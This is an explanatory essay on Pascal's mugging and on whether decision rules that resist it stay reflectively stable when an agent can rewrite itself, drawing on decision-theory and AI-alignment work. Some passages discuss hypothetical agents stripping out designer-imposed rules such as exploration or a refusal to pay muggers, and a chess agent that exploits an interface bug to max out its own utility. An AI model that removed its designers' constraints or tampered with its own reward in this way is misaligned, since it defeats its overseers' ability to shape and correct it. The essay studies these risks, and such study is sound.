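# Reflective stability of decision rules that resist Pascal's mugging

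## Pascal's mugging, three ways to refuse it, and the question of self-modification

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. A stranger asks for a small, certain payment in return for a tiny chance of a vast but finite payoff. Most people would quickly refuse, but an agent ought to pay if it follows the standard theory of rational choice and sets no limit on how much an outcome can matter to it. Philosophers have proposed amended rules under which the agent refuses, but the agent may not keep those rules. If it can rewrite itself or fix its later choices in advance, it may come to prefer a different rule, adopt it, and no longer refuse.

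### The mugger's offer

The problem is named after a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, in which the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation for very large numbers, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

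The size matters because of how Yudkowsky supposed an ideal reasoner would assign probabilities. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, makes a hypothesis less probable the longer the shortest computer program that expresses it. But a very short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky worried about an artificial agent built only to do this arithmetic, since it would have no separate sense that the answer was absurd. He wondered whether his own refusal came from ignoring small probabilities altogether, and said he had no satisfactory solution.

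Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into a promise. His mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers to return a multiple of the wallet's contents tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal at first gives him perhaps one chance in 1,000 of returning ten times the money, and a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times, because he doubts that the man has that much. The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and asks how likely it is that he has magic powers and will use them to keep *any* promise he might make. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger waits for this number before naming his promise, which is 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, so the deal has an expected surplus of nearly 100 days, and he hands the wallet over.

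Pascal's mugging involves only finite stakes, unlike Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument for believing in God on the chance of an infinite reward. A common reply to the Wager is that for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who punishes it, and the infinite stakes on both sides cancel. Equal finite stakes cancel only if their probabilities match exactly, and the mugger's word is presumably at least slight evidence that he will do what he says.

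Suppose that paying costs 5 units, that the agent's credence (its degree of belief) that the mugger will deliver is one in a billion, and that the mugger promises a trillion units. The expected gain from paying is 1,000 units, or 995 after subtracting the cost, while refusing gains 0. So the agent pays, and it would have paid any price below 1,000. A more sceptical agent is also vulnerable, because for any credence *p* above zero and any cost *c*, a promise larger than *c*/*p* makes paying the better choice, provided that *p* stays fixed as the promise grows.

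Some replies to that proviso challenge the agent's credence and leave its decision rule unchanged. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that a random person's claims about what they can do should correlate poorly with the fate of huge numbers of people. On one reading, the chance of affecting *X* people is about 1/*X*, so the vast number cancels out of the calculation. The online essay *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* objects that such a prior would also make it nearly incredible that people now alive can do anything about global warming, because that would affect so many future people.

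Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, let Pascal try something similar. He sets the probability of receiving *x* happy days at 1 in 10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000), which keeps the expected gain below a millionth of a day whatever the promise. The mugger then introduces a Boss, who has arranged for 2ˣ further muggers to make the same promise silently, and Pascal's total expected gain now grows without limit. Pascal can choose a steeper function, but his only reason for choosing it is that he wants to keep his wallet. Hiller and Hasan instead argue that Pascal might receive many other unspoken rewards for keeping the wallet, which offset the one the mugger has made salient.

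If a reply of this sort works, as it may, the unbounded maximiser does not need to change. The proposals below are for someone who thinks the mugger may deserve a small positive credence but still does not want to pay.

### Expected utility and its axioms

Utility is a number measuring how much an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

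EU(*X*) = Σ *p*(*o*) × *u*(*o*), summed over every outcome *o* that *X* might produce.

Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility. One argument for this appeals to the long run, in which average winnings almost certainly come close to the expected value. Kosonen's (2022) thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, gives a case in which this argument supports the opposite conclusion. Satan offers humanity a coin flip every fifty years. Tails brings fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth, and heads brings an astronomical number of happy planets. Over the 20 million flips available before the Sun ends life on Earth, the chance of even one head is unimaginably small, but the prize is big enough to compensate. An expected-utility maximiser with unbounded utilities accepts every time and almost certainly gets a billion years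 of agony. Refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the better policy, so anyone persuaded by the long-run argument ought to refuse.

The more serious argument starts from four conditions on preferences between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet all four behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
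- Transitivity: if the agent finds *X* at least as good as *Y*, and *Y* at least as good as *Z*, then it finds *X* at least as good as *Z*.
- Independence: a preference for *X* over *Y* survives when the agent mixes each, at the same probability, with the same third gamble.
- Continuity: if *X* is better than *Y* and *Y* is better than *Z*, then some mixture of *X* and *Z* is better than *Y* and some other mixture of them is worse.

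The theorem does not fix what the agent cares about, and it does not require utility to rise in proportion to happy days. It may even forbid that, because, as Kosonen points out, the axioms imply a bounded utility function. Roughly, an agent with unbounded utility can face a gamble like the St. Petersburg game, where each further coin toss halves the chance of winning and doubles the prize, measured in utility, so the expected utility is infinite. A mixture of this game and something terrible is then better than any ordinary good, however small the chance of playing the game. No mixture is therefore worse than *Y*, and Continuity fails. This argument assumes that the axioms cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.

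### Three defences

**Bounded utility** gives the utility function a finite ceiling and floor, so that no outcome counts for more than a fixed amount. If the ceiling is 1,000, the trillion units count as 1,000, and a one-in-a-billion chance of them adds a millionth of a unit, so the agent declines to give up 5 units for it. Promising more doesn't help the mugger. To get his 5 units, he would have to convince the agent that he has about one chance in 200 of delivering. The floor similarly protects the agent against a threat like the one in *Pascal's Mugging*.

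Where the bound lies makes a great deal of difference. An agent with a ceiling of 10 billion would value the chance at 10 and pay. For this particular offer the ceiling has to lie below 5 billion, and a mugger with slightly more credibility would require a lower one. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* presses a different complaint, that an immortal agent might one day reach its maximum, find every further act equally worthless, and sit down to starve. The complaint is a fair one against a hard ceiling. It has much less force against a curve that rises towards 1,000 for ever without arriving, since such an agent always has something left to gain. (The essay's own version of the bound is harsher than either, because it counts any payoff above the limit as zero.)

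A **probability threshold** is a probability below which the agent ignores an outcome or state. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed a similar rule in the early eighteenth century as an answer to the St. Petersburg game. In the simplest form, the agent sets the probability of every outcome below the threshold to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and then maximises expected utility. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent ignores the one-in-a-billion chance, treats paying as a certain loss of 5, and refuses.

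Under a probability threshold, the agent's credence alone determines whether it ignores the promise, however large the promise is. If the mugger could push that credence just over one in a million, the agent would count the full trillion and pay. Ignoring a probability can also lose the agent money. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a hypothetical friend who treats any chance of one in 20 or less as zero. You offer him a penny whenever a twenty-sided die shows 1 to 19, and he owes you an enormous sum if it shows 20. By his rule he cannot lose, so he plays. Thresholds also conflict with Independence, which exposes the agent to money pumps, series of choices in which it pays for what it could have kept for free.

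**Imprecise credences** represent the agent's uncertainty with a set of probability functions instead of one. An agent with no good reason to choose between one in a billion, one in a trillion and zero can include all three. Suppose its credences range from zero to one in a billion. Paying then has an expected utility from −5 to 995, depending on the function used, while refusing has an expected utility of 0 under every function. To choose between paying and refusing, the agent also needs a decision rule, and there are two main candidates.

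Under the cautious rule, the agent chooses the option whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. The lowest expected utility is −5 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent refuses, although it would pay under the same rule if faced with a threat. Under the permissive rule, the agent may take any option that no alternative beats under every function in the set. Refusing is better if the credence is zero and paying is better if it is one in a billion, so the agent may do either. This makes the permissive rule a weaker defence than it first appears, because an agent that hands over the money does nothing wrong by its own standard.

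Both results depend on the lower end of the range. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal gives a range from "infinitesimally above zero" to one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger accepts a range but rejects a lower end that is effectively zero, arguing that his offer is possible and that everything possible deserves some positive probability. He has good reason to insist. Suppose the agent gives way and sets its lowest credence at one in a quadrillion. A promise of 10 quadrillion is then worth at least 10 under every function in the set. Paying is better by at least 5, so the cautious agent pays and the permissive agent may no longer refuse. The defence therefore needs a range that reaches zero, or one whose lower end falls as the promise grows.

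| Rule | Expected utility of paying | Choice | What would make the agent pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded expected utility | 995 | Pays | |
| Utility capped at 1,000 | Just above −5 | Refuses | A credence above about one in 200 |
| Threshold of one in a million | −5 | Refuses | A credence above one in a million |
| Credences from zero to one in a billion, cautious rule | −5 at the lowest | Refuses | A lowest credence above five in a trillion |
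| Credences from zero to one in a billion, permissive rule | −5 to 995 | May do either | A lowest credence above five in a trillion |

Of these defences, only bounded utility lets an agent satisfy all four axioms. The threshold and the cautious rule both violate Independence. The permissive rule violates Completeness, because the agent may neither prefer one of two options nor count them as equally good. Agents that violate the axioms often disagree with their own earlier plans, which gives them a motive to modify themselves.

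### Keeping a rule

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it would approve of a successor that uses its own rule, and *reflectively stable* if it would build only such successors. A successor can be a separate agent or the same agent after it has edited itself. *Reflective stability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility is good enough. A satisficer would approve of building another satisficer, but it might also build an agent with a different rule if that option were good enough. *Dynamic consistency* is a separate property, which an agent has if it still prefers the choices it planned in advance when the time comes to make them.

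A satisficer can be reflectively consistent without being reflectively stable. Suppose it accepts anything worth at least 50, and that its life is worth 100 if it refuses the mugger and 1,095 in expectation if it pays. Both options meet the threshold, so it may refuse. If it plans on Monday to refuse on Tuesday, refusing is still good enough on Tuesday, so it has no reason to change its plan. It is reflectively consistent because it would approve of a successor that is also a satisficer, whose results would be good enough. But it is not reflectively stable, because it would approve just as readily of a successor that maximises expected utility, and the maximiser it might build would pay the mugger.

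For an agent that accepts only the best available option, consistency and stability differ only when two rules tie. Failures of dynamic consistency are more dramatic. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) illustrates them with the Allais paradox, a pattern of preferences that violates Independence. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first pair with a 34 per cent chance of getting to play.

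Now suppose that someone rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and the game continues only if it shows 34 or less. At 12:05, a switch determines which gamble the player gets. Before noon, she pays a penny to set the switch to the risky gamble. If the game continues, she pays another penny to set it back. If she could have welded the switch in place before noon, she would have, and rewriting her own later preferences would have worked just as well.

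Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively inconsistent if it wishes it had a different decision algorithm, which is a wider usage than the one above. He argues that every dynamically inconsistent agent is reflectively inconsistent in this sense, but that the reverse is not true. His counterexample is a parent choosing between box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. A superintelligence that can read her thoughts will kill her daughter unless she picks a box by alphabetical order, without weighing consequences. If the parent maximises expected utility and can edit her own code, she gives herself an exception for this one choice. Her preferences never reverse. She makes the exception because the superintelligence would punish her for following her usual rule.

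Yudkowsky does not count this against expected utility, and it is hard to see how one could, since any rule would fail if the world penalised agents for using it. He therefore confines the test to problems in which the payoff depends on the decision but not on the reasoning behind it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a similar condition in a proof about an agent that uses its initial beliefs to choose a whole policy, which specifies what to do in every situation that may arise. If the value of a policy depends only on the behaviour it produces, this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. The paper describes its results as sketches. The theorem also allows ties, so it is closer to a result about reflective consistency than one about stability.

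### Two questions

We can ask whether the agent would keep its rule, and whether its modified version would still refuse the mugger. The answers can differ, but people who hope that a clever enough agent will correct itself tend to treat these as one question.

For an unbounded maximiser that expects ten offers like the one above, a policy of paying is worth 9,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If it could bind itself, fixing its later choice so that it cannot reconsider, it would have no reason to bind itself to refuse. It therefore keeps its rule and keeps paying. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two consider how far that would help him plan to avoid later muggings. The advice depends on the possibility that Pascal is mistaken, so it gives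 an agent that is certain of its calculations no reason to change them.

Stability is therefore no sign that a rule is good. According to Arbital, an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips is also stable, because it only tries to build others like itself. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* likewise says that more than one decision theory seems to be reflectively consistent, so an agent whose decision theory its designers consider bad will not reliably correct itself.

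An agent that drops its rule doesn't have to start paying the mugger, either. The friend with the twenty-sided die ignores a one-in-20 chance of ruin in any single round, but over twenty rounds the chance of at least one ruinous roll is about 64 per cent, which he cannot ignore. Looking ahead, he therefore has reason to want a different rule. Suppose he replaces his threshold with a utility function that runs from −1,000 to 1,000. A one-in-20 chance of the worst outcome then lowers his expected utility by 50, so he refuses to roll the die for a penny. He also refuses the mugger. If he had switched to unbounded expected utility instead, he would still have refused the die, but he would have paid the mugger.

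## How an agent judges a change to its own decision rule

An agent considering rewriting itself chooses among the successors it could become, including an unchanged copy. It predicts what each successor would do in the situations it might face, and what the results would be. It then scores those results by its current decision rule and adopts the successor with the highest score.

Suppose an agent with unbounded utility expects to receive the mugger's offer of a trillion units once, and is deciding whether to cap its utility at 1,000. It predicts that its capped successor would refuse the offer and be glad to have refused. But the agent evaluates the change with its current utility function, which doesn't cap the value of the trillion units. It therefore assigns an expected utility of 0 to adopting the cap and 995 to staying as it is, so it rejects the cap.

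### Why a maximiser has no reason to change

The expected utility of a plan is a sum over the situations *s* in which the agent may find itself:

EU(plan) = Σ P(*s*) × EU(plan, given *s*).

If an agent's action in one situation does not affect the others, it gets the highest total by taking the best action in each. An unmodified maximiser would already do that, so no successor can score higher. This argument works because the value of the plan is a weighted sum of the values of its parts. Under a probability threshold or the cautious rule, the plan's value is not such a sum, so an agent that takes the best action in every situation may end up with a plan it considers worse than another.

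The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong wrote in *Closest stable alternative preferences* (2015) that the stability of expected-utility maximisers is "almost a theorem", subject to several conditions.

- Other agents respond only to its decisions, and not to how it makes them. The parent whose daughter will die unless she picks a box alphabetically has an excellent reason to stop maximising.
- Nobody puts social pressure on it to become something else.
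- Its own limits do not affect its motives. An agent that needs a week to work out the best reply to an offer might prefer a cruder successor that can answer in time.
- It has no relevant doubts about whether to trust its own later reasoning.
- Acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can predict one another, gives it no reason to change.

Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Demski and colleagues discuss, shows how a maximiser can want to change its decision rule even if nobody cares how it is built. Despite its name, the puzzle involves no tiny probabilities. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so a maximiser that takes the result into account refuses.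 Before the flip, however, a successor that would pay is worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45, and one that would refuse is worth nothing. The maximiser would therefore rewrite itself to pay. The expected-value sum no longer separates into independent terms for heads and tails, because the value of the tails term depends on what the agent would do on heads.

### Five ways through a decision tree

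An agent that violates Independence can run into a similar problem without any predictor. One example is the earlier player with Allais preferences, in a slightly altered game. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game continues only if it shows 34 or less. At 12:05 the player can now move a switch for free. The switch starts on "safe", which gives her $2,400 for certain. If she moves it to "risky", she gets a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Before noon she may also trade her ticket for a voucher that gives her a 33 per cent chance of $2,499.

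Before noon, she likes the risky setting best, with its 33 per cent chance of $2,500. The voucher is a close second, and the safe setting, with a 34 per cent chance of $2,400, is last. At 12:05, if the game is still on, she prefers the safe setting. What she does depends on how she treats her later choice.

- **Myopic choice** considers only the decision at hand, as if no other would follow. Her ticket is currently set to safe, so she trades it for the voucher.
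- **Naive choice** picks the best plan and assumes that she will carry it out. She keeps the ticket, intending to move the switch to risky. At 12:05 she leaves it where it is, and so ends up with the gamble she ranked last.
- **Sophisticated choice** predicts her later choice and takes it as given. She knows that she would leave the switch on safe, so she takes the voucher.
- **Resolute choice** follows the plan because she adopted it. She keeps the ticket and moves the switch to risky, although she would choose safe if she were deciding afresh.
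- **Binding** removes the later choice. If an attendant offers to weld the switch to risky before noon for a penny, the sophisticated player accepts, since she would sooner lose a penny than settle for the voucher.

The myopic and sophisticated players both take the voucher here, but only the sophisticated one does so because she has thought about 12:05.

Scoring successors is a kind of sophisticated choice, because the agent has to predict what each successor would in fact do. Editing her own preferences would serve the sophisticated player as well as the weld. The naive player sees no need for either, since she already expects to choose risky, and the resolute player will choose it without help. So we cannot tell from an agent's preferences alone whether it would modify itself. (Whether a resolute player has good reason to stick to her plan is another matter. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson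 holds, of a different case, that an option she could have taken earlier should not concern her now.)

Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice lead to the same actions for an expected-utility maximiser that meets Armstrong's conditions, because its best plan never includes a step it will later prefer to skip.

### Proofs about perfect and imperfect maximisers

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model this question formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each time step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also chooses either the policy it will use at the next step or the utility function that will determine that policy. The agent can make any modification at any time, which is more than a real agent could do, but if an agent with that much freedom makes no harmful changes, one with less freedom won't either. The paper also assumes that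 the agent's beliefs and utilities do not depend on the modifications themselves, which is close to Armstrong's condition that only decisions matter.

They compare three ways in which such an agent might value its future.

| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Policy it expects to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present or its future one | Makes itself easy to satisfy |
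| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one, whatever it changes | Has no preference about modifications and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will actually have | Makes only harmless modifications |

One example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its interface that lets it set its utility to the maximum permanently by typing a certain command instead of a move. The hedonistic agent types the command. The realistic agent still cares about winning and sees that a successor satisfied with any move would win fewer games, so it keeps playing chess. The ignorant agent makes much the same mistake as the naive player, because it assumes that its present policy will make its later choices even after it has replaced that policy.

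Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. They show that a successor policy that would do worse after some possible observation, and no better after any other, has a lower expected value than the present policy, so an agent choosing optimally does not adopt it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

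Bill Hibbard had earlier proved that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself. That is roughly a result about reflective consistency, because an agent could still break a tie in favour of changing. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties, so it comes closer to reflective stability. Only the agent's behaviour stays stable, since it may still rewrite its code in ways that don't affect its results. The guarantee also covers only the situations the agent reaches, so it might create a successor that would act badly in others.

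The theorem does not cover the agent that pays Pascal's mugger, because it assumes bounded utility. In the model, the agent receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and discounts later steps by a factor γ below 1, so its total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99, the maximum is 100, and no offer could be worth a trillion to the agent. For an agent with unbounded utility, we have to use the sum over situations, which works only if the expected utilities are finite, and they may not be. If every successor has some chance of one day playing a St. Petersburg game, with no offsetting infinite loss, then every successor has infinite expected utility and the agent has no basis for preferring its present rule to any other.

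An agent may also remove rules that its designers wanted it to keep. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often make a learning agent occasionally try random actions so that it does not get stuck with false beliefs about the world. Because this usually lowers expected utility, a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop. If designers only added an instruction to refuse muggers, an agent that still scored its successors by unbounded utility would presumably remove that too.

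All this assumes an agent that never makes a mistake. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model but let the agent fall short of the best available value by up to a small amount ε. They found that self-modification can then do serious damage. By step *t*, the expected value that the agent loses from that point on, compared with keeping its first policy, can be as large as

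min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The reason is discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1) × δ at the start, so a slightly careless agent may accept a successor that will do very badly later. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the most the agent could achieve is 10 units. The bound on its loss reaches 10 at step 67, after which nothing guarantees that the agent will achieve anything. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that agents would typically decline so fast. Discounted to the first step, the loss is still at most ε. It should worry only someone who cares about the distant future and introduced the discount for convenience, as Tětek and colleagues think designers often would.

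Other flaws are less dangerous. If the agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount rate, its losses do not grow with time. An error of up to ε per step in the utility function causes a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 units with the numbers above, whether or not the agent can modify itself. Such an agent keeps doing what it judges best, so it never adopts a successor it judges worse.

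One of the paper's examples applies to rare events such as the mugger's visit. An agent will make one of two observations, one of them extremely unlikely, and must then take the right action to get any utility. It may adopt a successor that takes the wrong action after the unlikely observation. The successor would then lose nearly everything, but that observation is so improbable that the expected loss stays below ε. (The paper has the successor take the wrong action after the *likely* observation, which must be a slip, since the expected loss would then be enormous.) An agent with bounded utility could likewise adopt a successor that mishandles muggers, with hardly any change in expected utility.

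Demski and colleagues address the condition about self-trust. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. In earlier work, agents tried to prove that a successor's conclusions would be true. Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, obstructs such proofs, and LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. Armstrong had noticed that the obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues build on his observation.

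Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later self. They therefore turn to an agent that chooses one action at a time, judging each by its initial beliefs. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, and it would do better to become an agent that chose both presses together. They show that if such coordination failures never occur, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

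In the most demanding version from Demski and colleagues, the agent does not know which actions it will later take, only that they will follow from its decision procedure. This is more realistic, since an agent that already knew all its later choices would have no need to deliberate. But this version requires strong assumptions. Each modification may change only one response, and the agent must know how good its best action will be before it knows which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. In his *Understanding Trust* project update (2026), Demski describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. In that paper, any action may disrupt the agent's computation, whereas the earlier paper had a separate class of self-modifying actions that always worked.

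These theorems all concern agents that maximise expected utility with a single probability function, so they do not apply to agents with a probability threshold or imprecise credences.

### The satisficer that builds a maximiser

Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a maximiser of some utility *U* never obtains less expected *U* than a satisficer in the same position, because it never passes up a better option. A satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its target can therefore turn itself into a maximiser and leave the maximiser to carry out the strategy. This will be simpler if the satisficer can easily rewrite itself.

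A reader asked why a satisficer would bother to become a maximiser if its prospects were already good enough. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would certainly meet the target, while remaining a satisficer might not. Another reader, BruceyB, gave an example in which remaining a satisficer misses the target. Sally the Satisficer wants an expected nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then offers her ten if she turns down the nine.

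Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because it meets her target. Her expected total as a satisficer is half of 8 plus half of 9, or 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would wait for the ten and expect half of 8 plus half of 10, or 9, which meets it. Sally therefore has to rewrite herself as a maximiser before the toss. The satisficer in the previous section was reflectively consistent, but Sally is not even that, since following her rule requires her to abandon it.

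Sally's trouble comes from choosing one step at a time. A resolute Sally would plan to turn down the nine and then do so, without rewriting herself. Armstrong took the example to show that a satisficer that chose whole strategies would often already behave like a maximiser. A commenter fairly noted that when several strategies meet the target, such an agent could still choose among them in its old way, and to that extent would remain a satisficer.

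A satisficer also differs from an agent with bounded utility, because its target applies to *expected* utility. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of ten, so a satisficer with a target of nine may accept it. An agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips values the same gamble at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and would much rather have nine paperclips for certain. A satisficer's target therefore doesn't protect it from Pascal's mugging, even before it changes itself, and it would have to pay the mugger if all its other options fell short of the target.

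In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong explains why satisficers can turn into maximisers but not the other way round. One can describe a satisficer as maximising *g*(E(*U*)), where E(*U*) is expected utility and *g* is 0 below the target and 1 at or above it. Since *g* never falls as expected utility rises, a satisficer can always accept what a maximiser would choose, whereas a maximiser rejects options that meet the target but fall short of the maximum.

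### An agent that avoids maximising

In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which wants its expected utility to lie between a lower limit *q* and an upper limit *r*. Unlike an ordinary satisficer, it generally does not want to become a maximiser, because a maximiser might overshoot *r*.

Suppose that the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receive whichever it picks as its utility. If it picks at random it can expect 1/2, and if it always takes the larger it can expect 2/3. To land in a narrow range around 25/48, it could take the larger number when both are above 1/2 and pick at random otherwise. Armstrong finds no natural utility function that would lead a maximiser to behave like this. (He gives the policy's average as 19/48, but the larger of two random numbers above 1/2 averages 5/6, where he has 1/3.)

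*Agents that don't become maximisers* describes an agent that has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, and wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. One action will be removed at random, and the agent will choose between the other two. If it picks 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, it averages exactly 5. These choices are circular, so no utility function over the three actions could produce them. But if the agent always follows a consistent ranking of the actions, its average falls outside the range, whichever ranking it uses.

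So the claim that every non-maximiser becomes a maximiser is false as stated, but the agent in the counterexample does not keep its own rule either. Suppose the three values are instead 0, 4 and 11. If the 11 is removed at random, the agent can get at most 4, which is below its range. Committing beforehand to choose cyclically still gives it an average of 5, so it makes that commitment. In the comments, Armstrong calls the design highly unstable and expects it to usually turn into something else very quickly.

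It also doesn't reliably protect the agent from the mugger. Suppose the range runs from 90 to 110 and, as before, the agent's life is worth 100 if it refuses and 1,095 in expectation if it pays. Paying for certain would put the expected value far above the range, but paying with a probability of 1 per cent would keep it just under 110. If the agent's life were worth only 50 when it refused, and it had no other way to raise that value, it would have to pay with a probability of about 4 per cent to reach the range. Armstrong objects more generally that such an agent can follow an extreme policy as long as it mixes in enough inefficiency.

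### Pressure from linked decisions

In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Armstrong also claims that agents that do not maximise expected utility are under pressure to change so that they behave as if they did. Given Completeness and Continuity, an agent that violates Transitivity or Independence is vulnerable to money pumps, and the more often it expects to meet one, the more it gains by changing. He thinks this pressure grows from none for an agent that makes a single decision to a great deal for one that makes trillions of related decisions.

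A rough calculation supports him. In the original version of the Allais game, the player paid one penny before noon and a second in the 34 per cent of games that continued, an average of 1.34 pennies a game. If rewriting her preferences cost $100, she should not do it for one game, but the change would pay for itself after about 7,500 games.

But the number of decisions matters only if they are linked in a way that makes her lose. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT (2023), also stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions about how an agent would behave in the sequence of trades. He thinks a crucial one is probably false.

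Armstrong describes two other ways for an agent to stop losing money, neither of which requires it to adopt expected utility. An "unlosing" agent keeps its old preferences and a record of its past decisions, and departs from its preferences only when following them would complete a losing sequence. An agent can also make an "ultra choice", in which it compares all possible policies at the outset and picks one. It then has only one decision to make, so a longer series of situations no longer adds to the pressure to adopt expected utility, and the rule by which it ranks policies need not satisfy Independence. The "anti-Pascaline" agent that Armstrong proposed the same year is of this second kind. His claim therefore seems right for a sophisticated agent that decides case by case and repeatedly faces money pumps, but much weaker for an agent that can commit itself to a policy.

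Real agents cannot remember everything they have done or foresee everything they will face. Armstrong suggests they might make a rough ultra choice. Alternatively, they might wait until the record of their past decisions grows too long to consult, then condense it into a utility function that fits those decisions. He expects agents with different limits on memory, computing power or foresight to settle on different stable preferences.

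Everitt and colleagues observe that, in a setting without self-modification, any policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns maximum utility to following that policy. The claim that such an agent will end up maximising *some* utility function therefore has content only if the function is about outcomes the agent already cared about, and even then it may not be the agent's original function. Armstrong reports that an agent that nearly maximises a utility *u* might become a true maximiser of something else. He mentions resistance to Pascal's mugging as an advantage of some unstable preferences, and asks whether the stable design that replaced them would still have the properties we wanted.

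Suppose an agent condenses the record of its past choices into a utility function, and the record contains one refusal to pay 5 units for a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion. To fit this refusal, the function must value the trillion at no more than 5 billion. If the agent had paid instead, the function would have to value the trillion at 5 billion or more. A single early decision could therefore settle how the agent treats all later offers of the same kind.

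Even an agent with a record of refusals need not adopt a ceiling. It could choose a function that counts small amounts at face value and grows with the square root of large ones. A trillion units would then be worth a million, and a one-in-a-billion chance of getting them would be worth a thousandth of a unit, so the agent would keep refusing. But if the mugger returns with a promise of 10²⁰ units and the agent's credence stays the same, the prize is worth 10 billion and the chance of getting it is worth 10, so the agent hands over its 5 units.

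## Bounded utility: why an agent would keep its bound, and when it would not

A simple utility function with a ceiling is

*u*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−*x*/*k*),

where *x* is the number of units the agent ends up with and *k* sets how slowly further units lose their value. Utility is 0 when the agent has nothing, and it climbs towards 1 without ever arriving. Suppose that *k* is 1,000 and that the agent has 100 units when the mugger asks for 5 of them in return for a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion. Before answering, it considers turning itself into an agent with linear utility, to which every unit is worth the same. It predicts that this successor would pay.

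| Successor | What it does | Score by the bounded function | Score by linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Refuses | 0.0952 | 100 |
| Linear | Pays | 0.0906 | 1,095 |

The trillion is worth almost exactly 1 to the bounded agent, so a one-in-a-billion chance of it adds less than a billionth to the second score, while giving up 5 units subtracts about 0.0045. The agent therefore declines to build the successor, as any maximiser would if it judged the change by its present utility function.

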